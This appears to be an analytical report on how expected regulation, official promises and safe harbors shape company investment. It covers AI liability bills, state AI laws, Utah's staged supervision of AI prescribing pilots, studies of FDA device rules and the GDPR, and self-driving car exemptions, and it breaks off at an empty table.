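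Kydland and Prescott assume that officials know the effects of their actions and that everyone agrees on the goal. Elections further weaken an official's promise, because a successor did not make it and may not share the goal.

The same reasoning can make a threat hard to believe. In their other example, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and says it will not pay for levees. People build there anyway because they know the government will protect the houses once they exist. A company makes a similar bet when it expects officials to adapt the rules to a service many people already use. The bet is safer for a robotaxi fleet with regular riders than for a factory that has yet to sell anything.

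### What a promise does to the factory decision

Suppose the company puts the chance of approval at 0.7 when an official promises to support its application. The chance rises to 0.9 if the official keeps the promise and stays at 0.7 otherwise. If the company thinks the official will keep the promise with probability q, its estimate becomes 0.7 + 0.2q. With no rival, it should build before the ruling only if the chance of approval is above about 0.895, so q must exceed about 0.97.

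If a rival would take half the market from a latecomer, the threshold for building is 0.62. The company would have built at 0.7 anyway, so the promise doesn't change its decision.

| Project | Build early if p is above | After the promise, build early if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose factory, no rival | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| The company can reuse 50 of the 100 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| The product takes one year to build | 0.93 | Never, since even a certain promise gives only 0.9 |
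| A rival takes half of a latecomer's market | 0.62 | The company builds without the promise |

A signal therefore matters most for projects already close to their threshold, which differs from project to project. If the chance of approval had started at 0.5 and the promise could raise it to 0.7, only the company with a rival would respond. It would build if q were above 0.59, while the company without a rival would wait regardless of the promise.

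Even when q is below 0.97, a credible promise can greatly reduce the subsidy needed to make companies build early. At q = 0.9, waiting is worth only $1.6 million more than building, so a subsidy slightly above that amount would tip the decision. Without the promise, the subsidy would have to be nearly $22 million. Saakstra's *Dynamic Investment under Transition Uncertainty* finds a similar effect in clean technology, where the threshold for going ahead falls as companies become more confident that a favorable policy will last.

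A promise can also make a company more valuable without bringing its spending forward. At q = 0.5 the company still waits, but the promise raises the value of its option to build later from 35.2 to 40.2, so its shares could rise on the news.

### Four safe harbors

Legislators and regulators have used the idea of a safe harbor for very different kinds of protection.

| Safe harbor | What it protects from | Condition | Legal status |
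|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, US Senate | Lawsuits over an AI product's errors when a licensed professional uses it for a client | Publish and update technical documents about the product | A bill that has not become law |
| SB 813, California | Nothing outright; a court may weigh an audit as evidence | An audit that follows a standard identified under the law | Signed in September 2026, effective January 1, 2027 |
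| HB 149, Texas | Penalties sought by the state attorney general | The company finds the violation itself; some lawyers read the condition more widely | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models, EU | Doubt about how to show compliance with the AI Act | Sign the code and follow it | In use since August 2025 |

Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill, the *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would give the broadest protection. A developer would be immune from civil suits over errors if, before deployment, it published the instructions that shape the product's behavior and a model card describing the product's training data, tests and limits. It could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety and it explained each redaction in writing. It would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new type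 of failure, and would lose its immunity if a missed update caused harm.

The immunity would apply when a doctor or lawyer uses the product, but not when a patient consults a chatbot alone. It would override state claims, except those over matters such as fraud, and would not excuse recklessness. The bill was supposed to take effect on December 1, 2025, but PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still listed it in a Senate committee in June 2026. A developer that publishes these documents on the chance that the bill passes risks much less than one that releases a riskier product because it expects immunity.

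California's law shows how much a proposed safe harbor can shrink. The first version of SB 813 to offer one, in March 2025, would have let private bodies chosen by the attorney general certify AI products. Certification would have been a defense against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. In *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity removes a reason to take care and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. The committee also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer lawyers opposed the bill.

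A later version offered only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut. In the final text, given in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The governor signed the bill on September 9, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), less than eighteen months after the version with full immunity. The state has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for approved auditors.

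The law lets companies skip the audits, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. The Chamber of Commerce had asked whether the standards would serve as advice, as unofficial benchmarks or as preconditions under other laws, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). The final wording answers only part of that question. A good audit may help a company in court, but a bad one, or perhaps the lack of one, could help the person suing it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she thought more audits would be required or expected.

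The Texas safe harbor is already law, but companies cannot be sure what it covers. DLA Piper reads it as protecting a company that discovers a violation through testing, or one that substantially follows the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a similar framework. Under the narrower reading in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, the company must discover the violation itself, and following a framework is a condition of one way of doing so. According to Best Lawyers, following the framework creates a presumption that the state can rebut.

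The narrower reading seems more likely, because the passage about frameworks that DLA Piper quotes ends with "an internal review process", which makes sense as another way to find a violation. Under that reading, a company that followed the framework but missed its own violation would have no protection. The difference matters because penalties run from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, according to Mondaq's *Texas Enacts Sweeping AI Law*.

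Texas also has a sandbox, a program in which companies may test AI under relaxed rules. Mondaq reports that the attorney general cannot bring charges over violations during the test, while Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* says the law's core prohibitions still apply to participants. Both can be true if the protection covers only rules that the state has agreed to waive. Best Lawyers noted in 2026 that Texas had announced no participants, that its advisory council had issued no guidance, and that the legislature would not meet again until 2027. A company therefore has few ways to settle what the safe harbor covers without a lawsuit.

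The European Commission published the EU's voluntary code of practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Until formal European standards exist, the AI Act lets a company rely on an approved code to show that it meets its duties. The Commission said it would focus on checking whether signatories followed the code, and during the first year would treat those that fell somewhat short as acting in good faith. It may also take a company's commitments into account when setting a fine.

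Signing does not make a company immune, and a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. The main benefit of signing is knowing what officials will look at. For a company that has already decided to sell in Europe, that may be worth more than a broader promise with unclear conditions.

### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that promised AI companies lighter rules. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also called for a federal bill that would override many state laws.

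An executive order cannot repeal a state law. A federal statute can displace one, as can an agency acting under powers Congress gave it, and a court can strike one down. Congress had already declined to act in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The order therefore raised new questions for companies about which laws the government would sue over, whether judges would accept that those laws interfered too much with trade between states, and whether the administration could attach new conditions to money Congress had already approved. In the meantime the state laws still applied, and a company that ignored one risked a penalty if the law survived.

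States kept legislating. Illinois lawmakers passed a bill in 2026 requiring annual outside audits of large AI developers, and California enacted SB 813 together with a registry of AI auditors. On August 3, 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent and predates the order. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI responded to the California signing by saying it would prefer federal requirements for independent assessment. The order promises fewer state rules, but it does not create the single national rule that a company may want more.

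The uncertainty the order created need not have delayed products. Suppose a state law cuts the value of the factory's product to 140, and a court might restore it to 200 by striking the law down. Building now yields 13.4 if the law stands and 62 if it doesn't. The company makes money in both cases, so it gains nothing by waiting. But a testing system designed for one state's law may be useless if a court strikes that law down, so the order gave companies a reason to put off spending on compliance, at the risk of a fine.

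### Approval in steps

Utah has taken a more modest approach, giving named companies temporary relief from particular rules. This relief can include time to fix a violation and changes to fines. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy grants it through agreements signed jointly with the agency that regulates the field. The National Law Review reports that the early agreements covered ElizaChat's mental health app for teenagers, Dentacor's tool for diagnosing dental conditions and Doctronic's system for renewing prescriptions.

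These promises are weak on paper. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement lasts at most 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions. The office can end it at any time for any reason, and the company has no right to continue. The agreement also gives no protection from lawsuits, and a company in the prescribing pilots must insure itself before it enrolls a patient.

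Utah relaxes its supervision of AI prescribing pilots as results come in. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI diagnoses mild acne and prescribes treatments from a short list of creams and gels. The Utah Office of AI Policy sets three stages of supervision for such pilots. In the first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, physicians review prescriptions every week, after the AI has issued them. In the third, they audit a sample of at least 10 percent every month.

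Before a company can apply to move to weekly reviews, its AI must agree with the physicians at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases. It must also never miss a "hard stop", a rule that blocks certain patients, such as minors or people with severe acne, or refers them to a doctor. A company that misses a benchmark stays at its current level of review, and the pilot returns to full physician review after a serious adverse event.

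Unlike a speech, this lets the company's own results affect its odds of the next approval. The company also knows roughly what results it needs, although the requirements can change. Doctronic's agreement first allowed the system to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the office later required 250 in each group of medications and removed two drugs from the list. The state medical board had been pressing the office on supervision, and 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter of concern in April 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

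A software company can probably accept these terms. It pays physicians and insurers while it operates, and if the office ends the agreement, it keeps its software and can offer it elsewhere. A company that had to build a factory would need more than a permission that might last only a year and cannot last more than three.

### What officials give up by promising

Utah's office keeps the right to withdraw because officials also gain by waiting. *Commitment as investment under uncertainty* treats a binding promise by a policymaker as an irreversible investment. A policymaker who commits loses the chance to respond to later news, and that chance is worth more when the future is less certain. The paper also finds that policy becomes sticky, meaning that officials need a stronger reason to make or drop a commitment than to keep their current policy.

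The officials' calculation resembles the company's. Suppose a binding promise today would bring a product to market earlier, which would benefit the public by 10 units if the product is safe. If it proves dangerous, having to allow it would harm the public by 100 units. Officials should make the promise only if the product is more than ten times as likely to be safe as dangerous, which means they must be more than about 91 percent sure it is safe. They will often be less sure than that about a new technology, which is also when companies most want a promise.

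*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) uses this reasoning to argue against passing AI laws early, and points out that what regulators hold as an option appears to companies as regulatory uncertainty. Rinehart thinks lawmakers can wait because existing consumer protection, product recall and discrimination law already applies to AI. But Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whom the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, argued that waiting for concrete harm before making rules for frontier models will almost certainly mean acting too late. They disagree largely about how much damage the first serious harm would do and whether anyone could undo it.

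Officials can make a promise less risky for themselves by attaching conditions or keeping the right to change it, but this makes the promise harder for a company to rely on. The RISE Act would not shield reckless developers from liability, and Zoox's exemption lets NHTSA change its terms as the driving system matures. A condition is less of a problem for the company if it depends on something the company controls and can check, such as whether it published a document on time, than if it depends on an official's later judgment.

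## What do studies find about expected rules and investment?

Companies rarely disclose how likely they think a ruling is, so researchers infer it from what companies file, fund and build. Medical devices offer the best record because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated them since 1976 and sorts them into three classes by risk. For AI, researchers have had only a few years and a handful of events to study, and they have mostly measured share prices, patents or venture funding, which don't exactly match a company's spending on a product.

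### The first device of its kind

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared companies that brought out the first device of a new kind with those that followed. The pioneers spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer in FDA review, which implies about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for the follower. The data cover approvals from 1977 to 2007, and the follower is the second company to enter the category, according to a conference abstract of the paper.

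Stern roughly estimates that a delay of that length costs a company more than 7 percent of its total spending to launch a high-risk device. Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation* puts the loss at more than 7 percent of the product's expected lifetime revenue, and adds that the delay uses up 16 to 21 percent of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself. The two 7 percent figures have different bases, but a loss of about that size is plausible, since launching 7.2 months late in the factory example lowers the product's value by about 6 percent.

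Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but fell meaningfully when the FDA published objective guidelines. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* describes Stern's distinction between uncertainty about how a product works in the body and uncertainty about the content and format of an application. Pioneers seem to have lost time mainly to the second kind, which an agency can reduce by publishing its requirements.

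In the factory example, a company that waits can lose customers to a rival. A device company that waits can also learn from the rival's application what the FDA will ask for. If that shortens its review by seven months, some companies should prefer to go second, and a market may stay empty for a while as each company hopes another will go first. The effect isn't universal, since earlier studies of drugs found that first movers get an advantage from regulators. Stern attributes the difference to the greater variety among devices, which leaves applicants less sure what the agency expects.

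Small companies were less often pioneers. The Smith School of Business reports that the share of financially constrained companies was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers. Stern calls this consistent with delays being more expensive for companies short of cash. Small companies might also be first less often for other reasons, such as smaller research budgets, but evidence from a rule change supports Stern's interpretation.

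### When the FDA loosened its rules

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied what happened when the FDA moved an entire type of device into a lower class. The maker of a Class III device has to run clinical trials, and the approval process costs $75 million on average by industry estimates. The maker of a Class II device only has to show that the device is similar to one already on the market, which costs $24 million on average and takes ten months. A Class I device needs little more than a registration, which takes less than a month.

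After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and FDA submissions both tripled relative to comparable device types whose class did not change. The new patents received three times as many citations, and the number of entrants that had never had a device approved rose tenfold. After device types moved from Class II to Class I, patent filings rose by 40 percent, and the price of procedures that used the devices fell by a quarter. Small companies and those with little FDA experience increased their patenting most.

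These moves changed what a company had to do before selling a device, and companies responded by inventing more. A rule about deployment therefore affected investment in capability, as we would expect from the factory example when spending has no other use. A better contact lens is worth little to a company that can't sell it as a contact lens. The response would probably be weaker for research that a company can use internally or sell in another form.

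Rogers' results measure how firms responded to a looser rule, though, and give little evidence about how they respond to expecting one. Manufacturers described the moves as unpredictable. The FDA took about ten years to reclassify soft contact lenses. After Congress told it in 1995 to review Class II devices, it reclassified those with fewer adverse events per year than a threshold it had not announced. Before the moves, patenting grew no faster in the affected device types than in the others. This fits Stokey's result that a firm keeps investing as usual if a decision could come at any time but probably won't come soon.

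The devices were also established types, and the FDA picked some of them for their good safety record. Rogers estimates that loosening the rules for every Class II device could be worth up to $132 billion a year, which extends the finding well beyond the types the agency chose.

The FDA's approval also protected manufacturers from many injury lawsuits. When devices moved to Class I, their makers lost that protection. Adverse events then became less frequent, and inventors wrote more about safety in their patents. The improvement was largest among big companies, which can't easily escape a judgment by going bankrupt. In a later group of devices that had never had the protection, moving to Class I made no notable difference to safety. The risk of lawsuits seems to have partly replaced the FDA's review as a safeguard, at least for simple products such as ventilator tubing.

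### What a demanding approval buys

A company that expects a strict review also expects customers to trust products that pass it. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, measured this using hospital data on coronary stents, the mesh tubes that hold open a blocked artery. The data covered 2004 to 2013, when the FDA required proof that a stent was safe and effective, while the private bodies that certify devices in the European Union checked only safety.

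European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average and American doctors among 11. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier, and 81 percent of the European products never reached the United States. The researchers could find a published clinical trial for only 20 percent of the stents sold solely in Europe, compared with 85 percent of those the FDA had approved. The American trials also had 4.7 times as many patients. Recruiting the extra patients took about nine months, which cost roughly $14 million per stent at the industry's estimate of $1.6 million a month.

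European hospitals learned from the American trials. While a stent was in an FDA trial, European doctors' use of it became steadier and increased on average. Use of stents outside American trials showed neither pattern, and hospitals learned practically nothing about quality from day-to-day use. Grennan and Town estimate that American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one for manufacturers, hospitals and patients together, and that Europe would have gained 5 to 8 percent by requiring longer trials. Heart stents are unusually important and doctors follow the research on them closely, so the benefit may be smaller for other devices.

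The stents that companies entered in American trials were already more effective and more popular in Europe than the others, which suggests that companies judged in advance which products could repay the cost. A strict approval process can therefore reduce the number of products while raising the value of those that pass. In the factory example, it would lower p but raise the 200.

Regulators can also reduce the return on a product by taking longer to approve it after the company has filed its patent, because the patent's term is already running. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 model of this effect, in which three extra years of protection for Class III devices would raise development aimed at Europe by 13.5 percent. The interval around that estimate is narrow, from 12.8 to 14.1 percent, but the estimate depends on the model's calibration. Until 2026, according to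 the same review, the claim that Europe's newer device rules reduce innovation had rested largely on companies' own reports.

### What investors expected from AI rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, years before any of its duties applied, so any effect it had on share prices that month came from expectations. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an event study published by the International Monetary Fund, finds that companies with both a deep presence in the EU and fast hiring for AI jobs had higher returns around the announcement than other companies. The effect was stronger for companies that use AI in ways the Act treats as high-risk, and for those that had already complied with similar rules. Company size, foreign sales and lobbying did not explain the effect.

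The paper's explanation is that investors expected experience with European regulators, an asset it calls jurisdictional capital, to become more valuable. Similarly, Rogers found that inexperienced companies gained most when the FDA required less. The companies with a deep EU presence also later earned a larger share of their revenue there when their competitors had less of a presence. These results compare some companies with others, so they don't show whether the proposal helped AI companies overall, hurt them or did neither. They also concern who would sell in Europe and don't measure research spending.

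*Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Shen 2025) ranks U.S. companies by how much their managers and analysts talked about AI on earnings calls. In the ten trading days after President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, shares of the fifth of companies that talked about AI most did 1.84 percent worse than shares of the fifth that talked about it least. After the launch of ChatGPT, the top fifth had done 1.49 percent better. The gap after the order shrank when Shen left out large companies, and the gap after ChatGPT shrank when Shen left out small ones. Shen concludes that regulation weighs mainly on large companies already committed to AI and that opportunity matters more to newcomers.

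Ten trading days is a long window for an event study, and other news about AI companies could have moved the prices. An order that imposes duties and suggests more may follow raises both expected costs and uncertainty, so we can't tell from a fall in prices which of them worried investors. More broadly, Shen finds that large companies with high exposure to AI earned higher returns from 2009 to 2024, as compensation for political risk. One of Shen's checks, designed to account for missing factors, gave mostly statistically insignificant results, which Shen attributes to the short period.

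*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market* (2026) finds that the companies whose shares respond most to a measure of news about AI policy also invest at higher rates, even after adjusting for industry and other characteristics. The paper connects this with a 2016 finding by Gulen and Ion that corporate investment is lower when policy is more uncertain. But it does not show that any company changed its budget in response to policy news.

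An actual ban had a larger effect on share prices. Mirova, an asset manager, summarizes a study of the weeks when Italy blocked ChatGPT. Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI did about 8.7 percent worse than similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Buying the most exposed companies and selling the least exposed lost 1.5 percent in three days and 5.5 percent over the 20 trading days that spanned the ban. The loss may have grown because investors revised their view of how long the ban would last, or because something else went wrong for those companies. The ban stopped Italian companies from using a tool made abroad, so the study is weak evidence about how much the developer of such a tool would spend.

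### Venture funding after the European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a longer record than the AI Act. Legislators adopted it in April 2016 and enforcement began in May 2018, so companies had two years to read the text. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2025) summarizes a study of 97,717 venture deals in 24 EU countries and the United States between 2014 and 2019.

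After enforcement began, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent relative to deals in the United States, and the money in them fell by 13 percent. Deals led by EU investors did not fall significantly in statistical terms. The economists estimate that American investment fell by about $1.6 billion a year. The fall was largest for companies whose business depends on data, and larger for companies raising money for the first time than for those that had raised it before.

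Some American investors changed roles instead of leaving. The share of European deals that included both American and EU investors rose by 37 percentage points, largely because Americans joined as junior partners of local investors who knew the rules. The average distance between the lead investor and the company fell by 14 percent. This looks like jurisdictional capital in venture investing. Counting only the deals that Americans led therefore overstates how far they withdrew.

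The withdrawal eased over time. Two of the four economists received support from the Data Catalyst Institute, which does not make the deal data wrong but is a reason to check whether other studies find the same result. Venture funding is only a source of money for capability investment, and a startup that failed to get an American lead investor may have raised the same amount from investors closer to home.

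### Evidence that rules changed little

Other researchers have found much smaller effects, or none. Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, tracked approvals, patent filings and venture funding for AI-enabled medical devices over six years, before and after the Act was announced. They used public databases, including those of the FDA and the World Intellectual Property Organization. They found no sustained and statistically significant change, except that averages in one source, from the OECD, differed between EU and other countries.

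An effect is hard to detect in medical devices because the Act added to approval requirements that European device makers already faced. Six years of yearly or quarterly counts may also be too little data to reveal a modest change. The result does rule out the collapse that some critics of the Act had predicted.

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation*, published by the London School of Economics, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) examined why the EU spends a smaller share of GDP on research and development than the United States. The gap was 1.4 percent of GDP in 2023. Using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, they attributed about half of the gap to the mix of industries, about half to divided capital markets, and a third to public research funding. They attributed only 1.7 percent of the gap to the strictness of regulation, with an interval from minus 4.0 to plus 9.7 percent.

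Those shares add up to well over 100 percent because the causes overlap, so they can't be read as separate parts of the gap. The top of the interval for regulation would be about 0.14 percent of GDP, which is still a large sum in an economy the size of Europe's. The strictness index also scores barriers to competition across the whole economy. It was not designed to register a draft AI law, and it does not measure what companies expected.

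The paper's analysis of individual laws has the same problem. EU patent applications in core AI were 98 percent higher in 2021 than the average for 2016 to 2020, compared with 79 percent in the United States and 102 percent in the rest of the world. But the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so much of the research behind that year's patents was probably finished by then. Privacy patents grew more slowly in the EU than in the United States after the GDPR. They grew faster in the EU, however, if only patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three are counted, which the paper treats as a sign of quality. European inventors from different countries may live close together, so this measure may also reflect geography.

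To check the result for the GDPR, Tomić and Dragičević built an artificial EU from a weighted mix of other countries that had followed the same path before the law. After the law, the real EU's share of privacy patents fell 4.6 percentage points below the artificial one's. They ran the same calculation on eleven other countries to see how often a gap of that size appears by chance. The EU ranked third of twelve, which they report as a probability of 0.25. Because even first place would have given one in twelve, or 0.08, the test could not have reached the usual standard of 0.05, however much harm the law had done. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that the law did no harm.

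The researchers counted the EU's published policy documents on AI, such as strategies, guidelines and drafts, and found that the running total tracked patent applications much better than the date of the AI Act did. They take this as a sign that companies respond to growing policy commitment long before a law applies. But a running total can only rise, and AI patents were rising steeply everywhere, including in countries without such documents, so the two could correlate even if the documents had no effect. The EU also published its plans alongside large subsidies for chips and research, and that spending moved so closely with the rules that the researchers could not separate their effects.

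*The Value Gap* (Becker, Benmelech and Monteiro, 2026) also suggests an explanation other than regulation for the gap between American and European companies. American listed companies were worth about a third more than European ones in 2008 and over 300 percent more in 2023. The size of a European company depends strongly on the size of its home economy, while the size of an American company does not depend on its home state. Small European companies also pay much more for capital. A market divided by national borders would produce this pattern. Some of those divisions are rules, though, and an index of how strict each country's rules are would miss the cost of complying with many different sets of rules.

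A rule can also bring in investment. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, followed data center openings in 158 countries as governments restricted the transfer of personal data abroad. In most countries, openings did not change. In a group they call downstream economies, openings rose by a third after restrictions as tight as the GDPR's. Openings of data centers that mine cryptocurrency, which have no personal data to transfer, did not change. Openings also had not risen before the restrictions tightened, so there is little sign that companies built in anticipation.

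### What managers say they will do

Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb ran a randomized experiment on expected rules, described in Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices*. Before a survey, four groups of managers each read about a different topic, either a possible general AI law, the agency that regulates their industry, existing law that already covers AI, or data privacy law. A control group received none of this information.

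The researchers then asked the managers in how many business processes they would adopt AI over the next year, and the average answer was about 3.4. All four kinds of information lowered that number and made managers rate AI safety as more important. This trade-off between adoption and safety was stronger in small companies and did not appear in the car and transport industry.

Managers who read about regulation also divided a hypothetical AI budget differently. They moved two to three percentage points toward developing a strategy, mostly from staff training and AI packages bought from vendors, and planned to hire more managers. Research on new AI products, the largest item at about 22 percent, was not among the items cut most. These companies use AI, so if they bought less, AI developers would first see lower demand and only later have a reason to invest less.

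Managers who only read about existing law also planned to adopt less AI, although their legal position had not changed, which makes it harder to interpret the result as a response to expected rules. They may have learned something they should already have known, or the reminder may have briefly made the risks seem larger. The second explanation would apply equally to the managers who read about a possible law. Either way, the experiment measured intentions, as its authors point out, and the managers lost nothing by giving a cautious answer.

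Expected rules can raise some kinds of spending for the same reason. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies of people who work on AI ethics and safety inside companies, reports that these employees often cite regulation, including laws not yet in effect, to get funding for their work. This matches the shift toward strategy in the experiment. It may also explain why the same news that slows a company's products can increase its spending on lawyers and auditors.

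Surveys report larger effects than most other data show. The *Dentons report*, by the international law firm Dentons, surveyed 450 business leaders in the United Kingdom, Ireland and the Middle East. Of these, 69 percent said they were delaying important AI investment decisions because they expected more regulation. The firm presents this as a problem of uncertainty, although the respondents said they expected rules to increase. Shen cites a 2024 Deloitte survey in which 47 percent of executives called regulatory uncertainty a top barrier to adopting AI.

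FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere* describes a survey of more than 1,000 technology companies in which nearly 60 percent of EU and UK developers reported launch delays and a third had removed features to comply with rules. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* also reports that a third of small European companies had removed features, while 60 percent had not made such changes.

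A respondent's claim that regulation delayed an AI decision is weak evidence that it did. Respondents face no penalty for exaggerating, and regulation is a more comfortable explanation for a slow project than a lack of money or ideas. In the Dentons survey, 63 percent had no formal plan for AI, so it is unclear what many of them were delaying. They also made bold predictions, with 98 percent expecting AI to bring in more revenue than human employees by 2042. Nobody asked how long the decisions would have taken without new rules, and there was no comparison group to show it.

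The sponsor also matters, because Dentons sells legal advice to companies that are unsure about rules, and it used the results to promote a report on how to proceed despite them. Even when every answer is real, a sponsor can bias a survey through its choice of questions, sample and headline.

The surveys are better evidence of what companies believe about the law. According to the FII Institute, nearly a third of EU AI startups in one study thought their systems fell under the Act's high-risk rules, while the Commission had estimated that 5 to 15 percent of all systems would. Startups may build riskier products than average, but some were probably preparing for duties that did not apply to them.

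### Does uncertainty do more harm than the rules?

Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, argue that unclear rules are far more disruptive than rules themselves. They wrote in April 2026 that President Trump's order against state AI laws might harm innovation by creating uncertainty. They consider the evidence on uncertain rules consistent, unlike the mixed evidence on strict ones. Their evidence on uncertainty comes from Stern's research on devices, from nanomedicine, and from studies of research spending and patents in other industries, including one about monetary policy.

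The models support part of the claim, because the company in the factory example built sooner under a strict but certain rule than under an uncertain one. This result is about timing, though, and a strict enough rule would stop the company from building at all.

Most of the studies change both things at once, as the table shows.

| Source | What changed | What the researchers measured | Does it separate strictness from uncertainty? |
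|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | Whether the FDA had published guidelines | Time in review | Largely, but for review time and not for spending |
| Rogers | The class of a device type, with little warning | Patents, entry, prices and injuries | No; a lower class makes approval both cheaper and surer |
| NBER | A privacy law with a known text and untested enforcement | Venture deals | No |
| Brookings | What managers had just read about AI rules | Stated plans | No |
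| *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* | A draft AI law | Share prices | No |
| Shen | An executive order on AI | Share prices | It separates opportunity from regulation, but not costs from uncertainty |
| Tomić and Dragičević | Three packages of EU law | Patents and research spending | No |

Stern's result is the best support for the argument, because applicants can learn from a published guideline what the agency wants without the agency necessarily asking for less. But the FDA may publish guidelines first for devices it already understands, which would have moved faster anyway. Seven months of review time is also small next to Rogers's finding that patents in the affected types tripled when the FDA loosened the rules themselves. Some of that increase may have come from removing the uncertainty of a clinical trial that could fail, but saving about $50 million per device is reason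 enough for many small companies to enter.

The GDPR's effects on business and investment may reflect the cost of the rule or uncertainty about its enforcement. Vinals Musquera and Brennen mention a study of 61 countries in which companies with heavy exposure to the EU lost 8 percent of their profits and 2 percent of their sales after the law took effect, with larger losses for small technology companies. Those losses look like the cost of the rule. The partial return of American venture investors suggests that some of them had been waiting to see how officials would enforce it. But under the kind of uncertainty Stokey modeled, investment should fall before the decision and overshoot afterward. The NBER summary describes a fall after enforcement began and only a partial recovery, which fits a lasting cost at least as well as it fits uncertainty.

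A study from outside AI comes closer to separating the two. *US capital market consequences of the Brussels Effect* examines American companies that an EU directive on sustainability reporting would cover, mostly through their European subsidiaries. Their shares fell on news that the directive was advancing. The paper attributes the fall to a higher discount rate, meaning that investors wanted a higher return for holding the shares, and cites increased share volatility and changes in option prices as evidence. If the whole effect had come from the cost of writing reports, investors would have lowered their profit forecasts instead.

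In the factory example, a higher discount rate would do most to slow companies that are racing a rival. Suppose investors become nervous and a dollar received a year from now is worth $0.85 today instead of $0.90. A company without rivals still needs a probability of approval of about 0.89 to build early, because the higher rate reduces the value of waiting as well as the value of building. A company that would lose half its market to a rival needs 0.69 instead of 0.62.

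New rules can also reassure investors. In a student thesis, Santos, Martins and Soares (2026) compared European cryptocurrency exchanges and similar startups with those in California, Hong Kong and Singapore from 2021 to mid-2025. They found that the EU's new regulation of crypto markets raised quarterly venture funding by 7 to 9 percent. Funding in late-stage deals rose by 14 to 17 percent, and those investors, who had the most money at stake, seem to have valued knowing what a license required. There was no significant change in early-stage deals, where companies had to pay for a license before they had much to sell.

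## How did expected approval shape investment in self-driving cars?

Several American companies developing self-driving cars had to guess whether the federal government would let them carry paying passengers in a car without a steering wheel or pedals. They guessed differently, and some of the results are now known. Comparing these companies can help explain why one built a factory while another wrote one off, which averages over many companies can't show.

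### Standards written for human drivers

Federal safety standards for cars are written for vehicles with a human driver. The brake standard, as Rivers quotes it, requires that brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". Other standards deal with mirrors and turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. According to NHTSA, Zoox's exemption also covers parts of the standards for defrosting, wipers, lights, window glass and the protection of people inside the car.

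Congress set the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year on commercial exemptions, called Part 555 exemptions after the regulation that governs them, so NHTSA can't raise it. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise the limit, but it was unchanged when Zoox received its exemption in July 2026.

NHTSA has instead tried to make exemptions easier to get. In April 2025 it opened its research and demonstration exemptions, previously limited to imported vehicles, to vehicles built in the United States. That June it announced plans to speed up Part 555. Wccftech's *Tesla Shares Rise By 4% After NHTSA Letter* reports that NHTSA said it had designed the process for traditional vehicles, and that self-driving applications took longer because they needed so much follow-up with applicants. The agency promised clearer instructions.

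The agency is also rewriting the standards themselves. By the end of July 2026, NHTSA had proposed changes to the standards on gear shifting, windshields, tire labels and brakes, and planned others on controls, lights, mirrors and stability control. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes the brake proposal, which would drop the pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation.

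| Company | Vehicle | How it dealt with the federal standards | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
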